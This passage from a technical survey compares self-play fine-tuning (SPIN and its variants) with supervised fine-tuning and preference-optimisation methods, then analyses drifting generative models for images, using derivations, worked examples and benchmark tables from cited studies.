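A response has a high weight if it has become more likely relative to the reference model, so the method tends to choose as negatives the responses whose probability has grown most. With $\beta=0.1$, a candidate whose log-ratio is 20 higher than another's is about seven times as likely to become the negative. If the chain stays at the preferred response, the positive and the negative are identical and the pair has no effect. DPO corresponds to picking a single negative without regard to these weights.

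If $\mu$ is the reference model and $\beta=1$, then $p$ is the language model itself, and the exact gradient is that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Any advantage over supervised fine-tuning has to come from other choices of $\mu$ and $\beta$ or from approximating the gradient.

In practice, the basic method uses a fixed pool of candidates. For the first two models in the table, these were ranked responses from several other language models, with the top-ranked one as the preferred response. For the third, the model generated its own candidates before training. OnMC-PO generates new candidates from the current model in each of three stages. A language model judged the results against GPT-4's answers on two sets of open-ended questions, and the win rates are averages over three seeds:

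| Starting model and test | DPO, random negative | MC-PO | OnMC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 25.07 | 30.86 | 30.52 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 42.01 | 52.75 | 52.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.74 | 35.84 | 39.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | 60.25 | 63.77 | 64.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 64.22 | 66.90 | 72.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 75.88 | 76.71 | 77.71 |

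MC-PO beats DPO in every row, but its largest gains, for Mistral-7B, are uncertain because DPO's scores for that model varied by about 7 and 12 points between seeds. New candidates helped both Llama models on AlpacaEval 2 and made little difference elsewhere. DPO with new responses and random negatives matched OnMC-PO on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 73.28 on Arena-Hard with the Instruct model.

Always choosing the candidate with the lowest weight gave poor and variable results. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's warning about lowering the probability of responses that are already unlikely, although Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the results to a less accurate gradient estimate.

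Another experiment tested nearly identical pairs by swapping two tokens in each preferred response and adding the result to the candidates. When DPO always used these damaged copies as negatives, its win rates fell to 1.08% and 3.17%, compared with 23.62% and 50.51% when it used random negatives from the same pool. MC-PO's win rates were 28.98% and 58.09%. The selection step added about 30% to the training time.

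These experiments used ranked preferences and did not include SPIN. A SPIN version could sample several responses per prompt from the opponent and choose among them during training. At the start of each iteration the choice would be random, because every log-ratio is zero. Later it would favour samples that had gained probability since the opponent was frozen. However, a response that the opponent never sampled could not be chosen until the next iteration.

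## Can self-play fine-tuning improve on supervised fine-tuning when both copy the same demonstrations?

SPIN and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) use the same demonstrations, and ideally both end at a model that matches $p_{\text{data}}$. SFT follows the likelihood gradient towards it, which requires no generated responses because the model is normalised. SPIN uses extra computation to generate responses as negatives. Yet Chen and colleagues found that SPIN raised a model's leaderboard average by five points, whereas more SFT on the same data did not help. Either SPIN's differences from SFT are useful, or SFT was a weak baseline in that experiment, and there is some evidence for both explanations.

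### The first update of each iteration is an SFT step

In the gradient of the SPIN loss, the weight of each pair depends on how far the demonstration leads the sampled response. At the start of an iteration the new model is identical to the opponent. Every lead is then zero, so every pair has a weight of 1/2. The sampled responses also come from exactly the model in training, so their log-probability gradients average to zero. What remains is

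$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SPIN}}=-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x)\bigr]=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The loss function $\ell$ affects only the constant, which is $-\lambda\,\ell'(0)$. SPACE, the bounded-reward method and IRIS also begin each iteration with a multiple of the SFT gradient. T-SPIN does not, because it has no reference model, so its pairs have unequal weights from the start.

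If SFT has converged, its average gradient is zero, and so is SPIN's. The reverse is also true. This holds even if the model can't represent $p_{\text{data}}$ and the set of demonstrations is finite, as long as the average covers many model samples per prompt. With one sample per prompt, as in practice, the negatives add noise to the SFT gradient.

SPIN can still improve on SFT for several reasons. SFT may have stopped too early, in which case SPIN's first updates continue it. Later updates within an iteration differ from SFT's and may work better. If the model cannot fit the data fully, SPIN may lead to a different approximation than SFT does. When demonstrations are few, the negatives may act as a regulariser. Training on the model's own text may also correct mistakes that never appear in the demonstrations.

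### The compromise when the model cannot fit the data

In a log-linear model, the score of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, and a softmax turns scores into probabilities. Zeng and colleagues use this form to describe a demonstrator who chooses among responses according to a linear reward. The normalising constant is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the SPIN loss:

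$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ell\Bigl(\lambda\,(\theta-\theta_t)^\top\bigl(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

The expression inside $\ell$ is linear in $\theta$ and $\ell$ is convex, so the whole loss is convex. The opponent's parameters $\theta_t$ therefore minimise it exactly when the gradient there is zero, which happens when the features have the same average under the data as under the opponent:

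$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\phi(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_t}[\phi(x,y')]$$

With several prompts, both sides average over the prompts. Their equality is the condition for maximum likelihood, and the likelihood of a log-linear model has no local maximum below its global maximum. So SPIN's resting points are exactly the maximum-likelihood solutions, for any positive $\lambda$ and whether or not the model can represent the data. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 covers more kinds of model but assumes that the model can represent the data.

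Take a model with one parameter, three possible responses and features of 0, 1 and 2:

| Response | Feature | Data probability | Best fit by maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.600 | 0.495 |
| B | 1 | 0.100 | 0.310 |
| C | 2 | 0.300 | 0.195 |

The average feature is 0.7 in both columns, and the best parameter is −0.466. The model cannot make B rare while keeping A and C common, so it gives B three times its correct probability. One might hope that SPIN would reduce this excess, because B keeps turning up among the negatives. But exact SPIN with $\lambda=1$, starting from equal probabilities, moves the parameter to −0.400, then −0.456, then −0.465. It is heading for the same compromise. (The threshold for $\lambda$ does change. Near the solution, the iterations converge if $\lambda$ is above 0.43, compared with 1/2 for a model that can fit the data.)

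Few language models meet the conditions for this result. Even if training changes only the last layer, a language model normalises its probabilities at every token, and the normalising constants for two different responses don't cancel. The convexity argument therefore works only for one-token responses. For longer responses, the SPIN gradient is still zero at the SFT solution, but that solution may not be a minimum of the SPIN loss.

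For example, let the scores of A, B and C be $\theta$, $-\theta$ and $\theta^2$, and let the data probabilities be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The best SFT solution is $\theta=0$, which gives all three equal probabilities. C is too rare there, but the only way to raise its score is to make A and B unequal, which lowers the overall likelihood. With $\lambda=0.1$, $\theta=0$ is a local maximum of the SPIN loss, so any small disturbance moves training away from it. The loss is lowest near $\theta=2.4$ or −2.4, where C has a probability of 0.97 and the KL divergence from the data is 1.90, compared with 0.06 at $\theta=0$. SPIN can therefore reach a different solution from SFT, but not one with a lower KL divergence from the data, because SFT minimises that divergence.

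### What the later updates do

After the first update, the negatives come from an older model than the one in training. Their effect is easiest to see with the linear loss, $\ell(t)=1-t$, which turns the SPIN loss into

$$L(\theta)=\lambda\,\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_\theta)\bigr]+\text{constant}$$

This has the form of Hinton's contrastive divergence, with the opponent in place of the short Markov chain. SFT minimises the first divergence. Subtracting the second lowers the loss as the new model moves away from the previous one. This second divergence has zero gradient at the start of the iteration and grows as the model changes.

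In the earlier two-response example, A has probability 0.5 under the opponent and 0.6 in the data. SFT pushes up the log-odds of A with a force equal to the gap between 0.6 and the model's current probability, which is 0.1 at first, 0.05 when the model reaches 0.55 and zero at 0.6. Linear SPIN pushes with a force of 0.1 however far the model has moved. The logistic loss weakens the push as the model increasingly favors the demonstrations over the opponent's samples, but at $\lambda=0.1$ the push doesn't vanish until A's probability reaches 0.98.

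So the later updates extrapolate, continuing in the direction from the old model to the demonstrations even after the model reaches them. This is a fault if the goal is to match the data, but it could still raise test scores if moving in that direction generally improves the answers.

### Matching the demonstrations and scoring well

Suppose A is the correct answer to a question, and the demonstrator gives it 60% of the time and the model 50% of the time. If SPIN overshoots and raises the model to 70%, the model now answers correctly more often than the demonstrator. By SFT's measure, however, it has become slightly worse. The KL divergence from the data has risen from 0.020 to 0.023, so the demonstrations have become a little less probable on average.

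The SPIN run in *SPACE* showed the same combination in a real model. In the first iteration, the model's probability for the demonstrations fell while its average benchmark score rose very slightly. SFT maximises that probability, so training on the same demonstrations with SFT would have raised it. By SFT's measure, SPIN therefore moved the model further from the demonstrations, at least on the training data.

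A higher benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that self-play learns $p_{\text{data}}$ better than SFT. The likelihood of held-out demonstrations would more directly test one kind of closeness to $p_{\text{data}}$, and SFT ought to do well on it. The classifier test suggested earlier would also detect text that the model produces but the demonstrator never would. The comparisons below use benchmark scores instead, so they can show which method gives the more useful model but not which one imitates better.

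Testing whether SPIN's gains come from extrapolation would take little compute. One could train a model with SFT, then exaggerate the difference between its log-probabilities and those of the starting model. If that did as well as SPIN, the generated responses would have contributed little.

### More passes over the same data

Chen and colleagues tested whether SFT had stopped too early by training for more epochs. They trained the Mistral-7B base model on all of UltraChat200k for three epochs, and the second and third improved the leaderboard average by no more than 1%. They also trained the released Zephyr model, which had already had one epoch on this data, for another. Its average fell from 58.14 to 57.23, with losses of about 3 points on both ARC and MMLU. A single epoch of SPIN on 14,000, 26,000 or 50,000 of the same demonstrations improved the model, with larger gains from more demonstrations.

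These results seem to rule out unfinished SFT as the explanation. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, however, describes a similar experiment with the same starting model and dataset and a very different outcome:

| Zephyr model | Start | More SFT on 200,000 | SPIN on 50,000, at its best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, six-test average | 58.14 | 57.23 | 63.16 |
| Original study, GSM8K | 26.76 | 25.85 | 38.97 |
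| Later study, ten-test average | 38.56 | 42.01 | 41.14 |
| Later study, GSM8K | 25.85 | 42.25 | 36.62 |

Additional SFT slightly lowered the GSM8K mathematics score in the original study, but in the later one it added 16 points and beat SPIN. The two SFT baselines differ far more on this test than SPIN and SFT differ in either study's average score, so whether SPIN beats SFT depends mostly on how the experimenters ran SFT.

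Part of the difference may come from the prompt template. The later study used the same plain template as Chen and colleagues, which was probably unfamiliar to the released checkpoint. If Chen and colleagues' extra epoch of SFT kept the checkpoint's original chat format, only SPIN could adapt the model to the plain template. Results on IFEval, a test of instruction following, are consistent with this explanation. More SFT raised the score from 2.76 to 19.31 on demonstrations the model had already seen, so new content can't explain the gain. The number of epochs and the learning rate could also matter.

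In the later study, SPIN has almost no advantage over SFT when both use the same amount of data. Two epochs of SFT on 50,000 demonstrations reached an average score of 40.65. SPIN scored lower in three of its five iterations, and its best iteration was only 0.49 points higher. Even that comparison favours SPIN, because the best iteration is chosen after seeing the test scores.

### Doing as much with fewer demonstrations

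Both *SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* claim that self-play needs fewer demonstrations than SFT. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, T-SPIN averaged 42.56 after two iterations on 50,000 demonstrations, which is 1.91 points above SFT on the same number and 0.55 above SFT on all 200,000. The paper describes this as comparable or better performance from 25% of the data.

The percentage is misleading because the Zephyr model had already trained on all of UltraChat200k before T-SPIN began. A quarter of the demonstrations was enough only for the T-SPIN stage, so the experiment doesn't show what results to expect from 50,000 demonstrations alone.

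T-SPIN's lead over the larger SFT run also comes entirely from IFEval, where it scored 26.98 and SFT scored 19.31. On the other nine tests, SFT averaged 44.53 and T-SPIN 44.29. After five iterations, T-SPIN led on those nine tests as well, but only by 0.3 points.

*SPACE* avoids the problem of earlier exposure by starting from the Mistral-7B base model. It ran two iterations of SPACE on 12,000, 25,000 and 50,000 demonstrations, and SFT on 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000. SFT's average score levelled off over this range, and SPACE scored higher with fewer demonstrations. With 50,000, SPACE averaged 51.48, up from 48.42 for the base model.

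The comparison still has gaps. The 400,000 demonstrations are the same 200,000 repeated, so the last SFT point tests more repetition rather than more data. No SFT run uses 50,000 demonstrations or fewer, so the methods can't be compared with the same number of demonstrations. SPACE also reduces the number of demonstrations needed more than it reduces computation. Over two iterations of two epochs each, the model trains on each demonstration four times, so it processes 200,000 positives and 200,000 negatives, and it also has to generate the negatives.

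Increasing SFT's training set from 100,000 to 200,000 different demonstrations should give a better estimate of $p_{\text{data}}$, but it barely changed the scores. SPACE's gain from 50,000 demonstrations is therefore unlikely to come from copying the demonstrator more accurately. It probably comes from something the benchmarks reward and SFT doesn't supply, such as extrapolation or a different pattern of errors. Poorly chosen settings could also make SFT plateau at a low score, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

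### Repeating the comparison on other models

The cleanest comparison comes from a group that developed neither SPIN nor SPACE. In their 2026 study of self-play as adversarial imitation, Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, using five random seeds. SFT and SPIN were both baselines for their own method, so they had little reason to favour one over the other. These are the averages over ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande:

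| Model | Start | SFT | SPIN, iteration 1 | SPIN, iteration 2 | SPIN, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.00 | 64.43 | 64.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.19 | 64.36 | 64.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 | 72.97 | 73.44 | 73.35 |

After one iteration, SPIN was behind SFT on all three models. After three iterations, it was 0.10 points behind on one and 0.17 and 0.07 points ahead on the others. The table gives no spread between seeds, but differences this small are probably noise. SPIN therefore needed three rounds of generation and training to roughly match SFT.

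The four tests leave out GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval, where self-play has gained the most elsewhere. But they are sensitive enough to have shown a difference as large as the one Chen and colleagues found on the same four tests, where SPIN gained 1.7 points over its starting model and an extra epoch of SFT lost 1.3. The starting models more likely explain the disagreement. Zephyr had already been trained on the demonstrations once, whereas SFT could still improve all three models here.

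Other groups' results are mixed. In a single run by Shen and colleagues, SPIN slightly beat their supervised model on MT-Bench. But in Cai and colleagues' Countdown experiment, a method much like SPIN did no better than SFT and then got worse.

The newer self-play methods do better. In Li and colleagues' experiment, SPACE scored 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 points higher than SFT on the three models, and their own bounded-reward method scored 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points higher. The lead shrinks for the largest model, although that model also had the least to gain from SFT. Both methods begin every iteration with an SFT step, so if the SFT baseline was well tuned, their advantage must come from the later updates. But the group that proposed the bounded-reward method also produced its results, and baselines rarely get as much tuning as new methods.

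### A reward model as a regulariser

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, propose learning a reward from the demonstrations during the SFT stage. Their model must be the best response to some reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model. As in Cai and colleagues' derivation, this best response is $p_r(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Training then chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under $p_r$. The paper proves that this is equivalent to a game in which the reward tries to score demonstrations above the policy's responses:

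$$\max_r\,\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here $y$ is a demonstration and $\tilde y$ is a sample from the policy $\pi$. The paper credits this contrast for the method's ability to tell good responses from bad ones. But the equivalence also works in the other direction. For a given reward, the best policy is $p_r$, and substituting it into the game gives

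$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log\frac{p_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

which is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations plus a constant. The policy's samples only supply the slope of the normalising constant, as in any energy-based model. If the reward can be any function, $p_r$ can be nearly any distribution and the solution is the same as SFT's. An advantage has to come from restricting the reward, or from stopping before the game reaches its solution.

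The paper's example relies on such a restriction. A prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model, and the only demonstration is the third. SFT gives the third response all the probability. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, the new method gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$. With $R/\beta=3$ that is 0.91, which leaves about 0.05 for each of the others. This is sensible when one demonstration provides little evidence about the other responses. SFT with a limit on how far the log-probabilities may move would give the same result without a reward model or any samples.

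Li and colleagues trained models on only the chosen responses from Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which people chose between two responses. On test prompts, their two algorithms gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, while SFT did the reverse. None of these methods had seen a rejected response, so the negatives evidently changed what the model learned. However, a long text has a lower total probability than a short one, so response length may explain part of the difference. The paper's main benchmark result is a modest rise in the leaderboard average, from 59.47% to 61.03%.

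One of the two algorithms learns the reward implicitly, through the model's own probabilities, and the paper notes that it closely resembles SPIN. The paper proves that this algorithm approaches a stationary point of its objective in a finite number of steps, which Chen and colleagues don't prove for SPIN. At a stationary point the likelihood has zero slope, so the result doesn't guarantee a better model than SFT.

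The case for negatives looks stronger when there are very few demonstrations. *Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh et al., 2024) adapts a model to one person's writing style using fewer than ten examples. Its method, DITTO, treats each example as preferred to responses from the model and from its earlier checkpoints. DITTO's win rates averaged 19 percentage points higher than those of prompting with examples, SFT and other self-play methods across benchmarks of emails, news articles and blog posts and a study with 16 users.

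With so few examples, SFT soon memorises the texts, and the model learns nothing more about the author's habits from further training. Each new sample from the model gives DITTO another comparison between the author's style and the model's default. Extrapolation may even help here, since readers judging style could well prefer an exaggerated version to a faint one. The result may not hold for UltraChat, where SFT has tens of thousands of demonstrations and overfits much more slowly.

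### Training on the model's own text

SFT teaches the model to continue the demonstrator's text, but in use the model has to continue its own, and an early mistake can lead it into contexts that no demonstration covers. Research on imitation learning has found the same problem in other settings, so *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* gives it as a reason to expect more from reward learning than from SFT.

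Self-play does train in the contexts that the model's own text reaches, but it can only lower the probability of the tokens the model chose there, and no demonstration shows what should have come next. The SPIN paper cites 2011 work by Ross and colleagues that addresses this by asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner has reached, but SPIN itself never gets that information. At the start of each iteration, SPIN's corrections to the model's own text also cancel on average, by the gradient identity.

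Later in the iteration they no longer cancel, and an example from Chen and colleagues shows the kind of change they could cause. Asked how people in Southampton commute, the starting model gave invented percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. The demonstration included a disclaimer about having no current data and mentioned buses, trains and taxis. After one round of SPIN, the model gave a similar disclaimer and left out the percentages. SPIN had directly lowered the probability of the invented figures, but SFT on the demonstration's disclaimer could have had the same effect. After iteration 2, the model still invented growth figures for Horsham.

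Swamy and colleagues make a more general objection in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They compare two ways of training on human preferences. One fits the model directly to the data, and the other first learns a reward and then uses reinforcement learning on fresh samples. Generating samples creates no new information about what people prefer. If the reward and the model can express the same set of solutions, both methods lead to the same maximum-likelihood answer under ideal conditions. The argument carries over to demonstrations, because the model's own responses contain no new information about the demonstrator.

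Yet training through a reward often works better in practice. Swamy and colleagues find most support for the explanation that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. Limited data may be enough to learn a simple judge, and reinforcement learning then searches only among models that do well by that judge, while direct fitting does not narrow the search this way.

SPIN can't easily benefit from this. Its reward is the log-ratio of two language models, so it is as complicated as the model, and there is no simpler judge to learn first. The same applies to SPACE and the bounded-reward method. Methods with a separate critic, such as RARO, could benefit. But RARO's lead over SFT came partly from learning to reason before answering, so that lead only weakly supports the explanation.

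### The ceiling

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits how good SPIN can make a model. SFT has the same limit.

The limit applies to the model's distribution, so its test score can still exceed the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator answers a question correctly 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% over many different mistakes. A model that matches this distribution exactly will be right every time if it always gives its most probable answer. A SPIN model that overshoots can also score higher than the demonstrator, as in the example where it reached 70%.

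Neither effect can keep improving the model, because the training doesn't measure whether answers are correct. If the model were already right 70% of the time and the demonstrator only 60%, both SFT and SPIN would lower the model's accuracy, and SPIN with a small $\lambda$ could push it well below 60%. Extrapolation helps only while the demonstrator is better than the model, and it exaggerates the demonstrator's faults as well as its strengths.

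On MT-Bench, Chen and colleagues' SPIN models scored well below the model that supposedly wrote the demonstrations, so they could still have improved through imitation when their gains stopped. Chen and colleagues suggest changing the target distribution during training to raise the limit on performance. A person or model would then have to supply better responses than the original demonstrations, or judge which responses are better, as GPT-4 did for the pairs that further improved the final SPIN model.

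## Do image generators trained against their own samples show the same behaviour?

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, train a network that turns random noise into an image in a single pass. They use the network's own samples as negatives, but need neither a Markov chain sampler nor a discriminator. One update goes as follows:

1. Generate a batch of samples from random noise. These are also the negatives.
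2. Draw a batch of positive samples from the data.
3. For each generated sample, compute a small movement towards nearby positives and away from nearby negatives.
4. Train the network to output the moved point from the same noise, treating that point as a fixed target.

The movement at a point $x$ is the drifting field:

$$V(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[k(x,y)\,(y-x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[k(x,y)]}-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_\theta}[k(x,y')\,(y'-x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_\theta}[k(x,y')]},\qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|/\tau}$$

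The kernel $k$ gives more weight to closer points, and $\tau$ sets its width. Each fraction is a weighted average of the steps from $x$ to other points, which are data points in the first fraction and the model's samples in the second.

### The field on a line

Suppose half the data are at 0 and half at 2, the generator outputs 0 and 1 equally often, and $\tau=1$. The field at the two outputs is then:

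| Output | Average step to the data | Average step to the outputs | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.238 | +0.269 | −0.031 |
| 1 | 0.000 | −0.269 | +0.269 |

The output at 1 is equally far from both data points, so their pulls cancel and only the push from the output at 0 moves it. If the generator learns each moved point exactly, the output that started at 1 moves to 1.27, 1.54, 1.76, 1.90 and 1.96 over five updates, while the one that started at 0 stays within about 0.04 of 0.

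The same rule avoids the endless circling of the Dirac-GAN. When all the data is at 0, the field at the generator's output $\theta$ is $-\theta$, so one full step reaches the data. The field depends only on the current samples, so it cannot lag behind the generator the way a discriminator does.

A generator that cannot represent the data can still converge to the wrong distribution. Training stops when the parameter updates from the field average to zero, even if the field itself is not zero. Suppose the data are at −1 and 1, but the generator can output only a single number $\theta$. For $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the field is $\tanh(\theta/\tau)-\theta$, where $\tau$ is the kernel width. Where training settles depends on $\tau$. With $\tau=2$, it settles at 0, a value that never occurs in the data. With $\tau=0.5$, it settles at 0.96 or −0.96, close to one half of the data and far from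 the other.

### Results on ImageNet

Deng and colleagues' generator achieves a Fréchet inception distance of 1.54 on 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images when it works on compressed images, and 1.61 when it outputs pixels directly. The best earlier one-pass result in their comparison is 1.72. Diffusion models that run the network hundreds of times achieve between 1.26 and 2.27 on the same kind of compressed images. Lee and colleagues' energy-based model achieved 3.82 with 40 to 60 sampler steps.

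These results depend on a second network, an image encoder that Deng and colleagues train beforehand and then freeze. They compute most of their fields on the encoder's features, and could not make the method work on ImageNet without an encoder. They suggest that distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity, and that a batch gives too noisy an estimate of the field in so many dimensions. The method works without an encoder in robot control, where the data have far fewer dimensions.

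A better encoder also makes a large difference. In short training runs, the Fréchet inception distance fell from 8.46 with a small encoder to 3.36 with a larger one that had also learned to classify ImageNet images. That classification training might make the score look better than the images deserve, since the distance is computed with a network trained on ImageNet labels. But the final model still scored 1.72 without it, so the classification training accounts for only a small part of the result.

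Batch size also affects the distance. With 64 generated samples per class, Deng and colleagues got a distance of 20.43 using one positive per class and 8.46 using 64. In *Lookahead Drifting Model*, Zhang, Niwa and Kleijn (2026) trained a drifting model on CIFAR-10 with one processor and 384 samples per update. Its distance stalled near 30 between 30,000 and 50,000 updates. With eight processors and about four times as many samples, the distance reached 19.39. Their own variant computes a second field from the moved points and adds it to the first. On one processor, its distance reached 17.12, then rose to 18.81. They tested the variant only on CIFAR-10 and simple artificial data.

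### A match makes the field vanish

If the generator matches the data, the two fractions in the field are the same expression, so their difference is zero at every point. Deng and colleagues tested how much this balance matters by multiplying one of the two parts:

| Field | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|
| Balanced | 8.46 |
| Attraction × 1.5 | 41.05 |
| Repulsion × 1.5 | 46.28 |
| Attraction only | 177.14 |

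In the example on the line, multiplying the attraction by 1.5 would move outputs that already match the data at 0 and 2 towards each other by 0.12 each. Deng and colleagues also tried a field that weights some places more than others but is still zero when the outputs match the data. It scored 8.48, so the right fixed point matters rather than the exact form of the field.

Sometimes they move the fixed point on purpose. To make images more typical of their class $c$, they add real images of all classes to the negatives. The mixture of negatives then matches the class's data when

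$$p_\theta(x|c)=\alpha\,p_{\text{data}}(x|c)-(\alpha-1)\,p_{\text{data}}(x)$$

where $\alpha$ grows with the share of added images. If a feature appears in 60% of a class and 30% of all images, the target at $\alpha=1.5$ is 75%. At $\alpha=3$ it would be 120%, which no generator can reach, so the field cannot vanish everywhere. The score of 1.54 comes from $\alpha=1$, where the target is the data distribution.

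On ImageNet, the training loss cannot show whether the model has reached the fixed point, because Deng and colleagues rescale each field in every batch to a fixed average size. Without rescaling, the loss would equal the field's average squared size. When the model's samples nearly match the data, most of the remaining field is sampling noise, and rescaling makes it as large as the earlier corrections. Deng and colleagues also keep a running average of the weights, which should smooth out some of this noise.

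### Does a vanishing field mean a match?

*A Unified View of Score-Based and Drifting Models* (2026) points out that training evaluates the field only at the generator's own outputs, so a loss of zero does not guarantee that the generator's distribution matches the data. *Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models* (2026) gives a counterexample with the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2}$. One distribution is split equally between 0 and 1, and the other between two points $a$ and $b$. The paper proves that for some $a$ between −1.5 and −1.2 and some $b$ between 0.6 and 0.9, the field is zero at both 0 and 1.

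Solving the equations gives $a\approx-1.33$ and $b\approx0.74$. If these are the data, a generator that outputs 0 and 1 is at an unstable fixed point. If the lower output starts slightly to the left of 0, the field moves the outputs to −1.33 and 0.74, which match the data. If it starts slightly to the right, the outputs settle at a stable fixed point of about 0.36 and 0.98, where both are near 0.74 and neither is near −1.33. So even a generator that can represent the data exactly can have a stable false fixed point.

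Deng and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that both distributions give some probability to every region, for example because of a little added noise. A field that vanishes at all the generator's outputs then vanishes everywhere. For a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, they prove that this implies a match. The field can be written as

$$V(x)=\sigma^2\,\nabla_x\bigl[\log \hat p_{\text{data}}(x)-\log\hat p_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

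where the hats mark distributions blurred by the kernel. If the field is zero everywhere, the two log-probabilities differ by a constant, which must be zero because both distributions add up to one. The blurred distributions are then equal, and Gaussian blurring never turns two different distributions into the same one. *Friction-Augmented Drifting Models for Resource-Efficient Domain Translation* (2026) strengthens this result by requiring an exact zero only throughout some open region, however small.

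This formula fails for the Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-y\|/\tau}$, which the ImageNet models use. For this kernel, Deng and colleagues prove the converse only when both distributions are Gaussian. They also give a broader argument, which assumes that both distributions are mixtures of a finite set of basis functions whose interactions are linearly independent at the points where the field is zero. They expect this to hold in general, but leave a full proof open. *Identifiability and Stability of Generative Drifting in the Companion-Elliptic Kernel Family* (2026) proves the converse for arbitrary distributions and a family of kernels that includes the Laplace kernel, according to Stéphanovitch and Aamari in *Convergence rates for generative drifting flows* (2026).

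These proofs concern a field on the images themselves. Deng and colleagues argue that the guarantee extends to their ImageNet loss, because it includes one such field alongside fields on the encoder's features. If the whole loss were zero, every field in it would be zero, but training could also stop because pushes from different fields cancel. The image field also did not work on ImageNet by itself.

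### A small field and a large error

In practice the field never becomes exactly zero, and *Identifiability and Stability of Generative Drifting in the Companion-Elliptic Kernel Family* shows that a small field within a bounded region does not imply a small overall error, because some probability may lie far outside that region. The field can also be small despite a large error when two modes are far apart. Suppose half the data are at 0 and half at 20, but three quarters of the generator's samples are at 0. With the Laplace kernel and $\tau=1$, the field at both points is less than 0.0000001, so the wrong shares persist almost indefinitely. Persistent chains in an energy-based model have the same problem when no chain can cross between modes. Rescaling the field helps little if samples are also moving within their modes, because those larger movements set the scale.

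The ImageNet models use three kernel widths. Even with the widest kernel, a point at the average distance has a weight of only $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, compared with 1 for a point at distance zero. But the models don't seem to miss many modes. Deng and colleagues measured recall, roughly the share of real images that lie close to generated ones in a feature space. It was 0.62 for their best model, compared with 0.57 and 0.59 for two diffusion models and 0.53 for the better of two GANs. Recall would not detect modes that are present in the wrong proportions.

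*Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models* (2026) derives a bound on the error from measurements of the field at selected points, but only for distributions built from a finite set of basis functions or close to such a set.

### Why fine detail converges slowly

Stéphanovitch and Aamari study an ideal version of drifting with unlimited data, exact fields and infinitely small steps. Even then, a kernel of fixed width corrects fine detail very slowly, because blurring almost erases it before the comparison. They start by analysing a small ripple on a uniform distribution over a circle. If the ripple has $n$ waves around the circle, its size shrinks exponentially at a rate of

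$$\sigma^2n^2e^{-\sigma^2n^2/2}\quad\text{(Gaussian kernel)},\qquad \frac{2\tau^2n^2}{(1+\tau^2n^2)^2}\quad\text{(Laplace kernel)}$$

With both widths equal to 1, these are the times needed to halve the ripple. The last column is for their remedy, which averages over kernel widths:

| Waves | Gaussian kernel | Laplace kernel | Average over widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
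| 5 | 7,400 | 9.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | $4\times10^{19}$ | 35 | 0.7 |

The methods measure time in different units, so only the changes down each column are meaningful. Stéphanovitch and Aamari go on to prove lower bounds for the full equations, not just for small ripples. If the data distribution can be any density of smoothness $\beta$ in $d$ dimensions, the worst-case KL divergence after time $t$ is at least a constant times $(\log t)^{-\beta}$ with a Gaussian kernel. With a Laplace kernel it is at least a constant times

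$$\left(1+\frac{t}{\tau^{d+1}}\right)^{-2\beta/(d+1)}$$

For $\beta=2$ and large $t$, halving the Laplace bound means multiplying the total time by about 1.4 in one dimension and by about 40 million in 100 dimensions. Convergence may be faster on real images than in the worst case, and an encoder changes the space in which the kernel compares them. But neither more data nor a larger network removes the slowdown in high dimensions.

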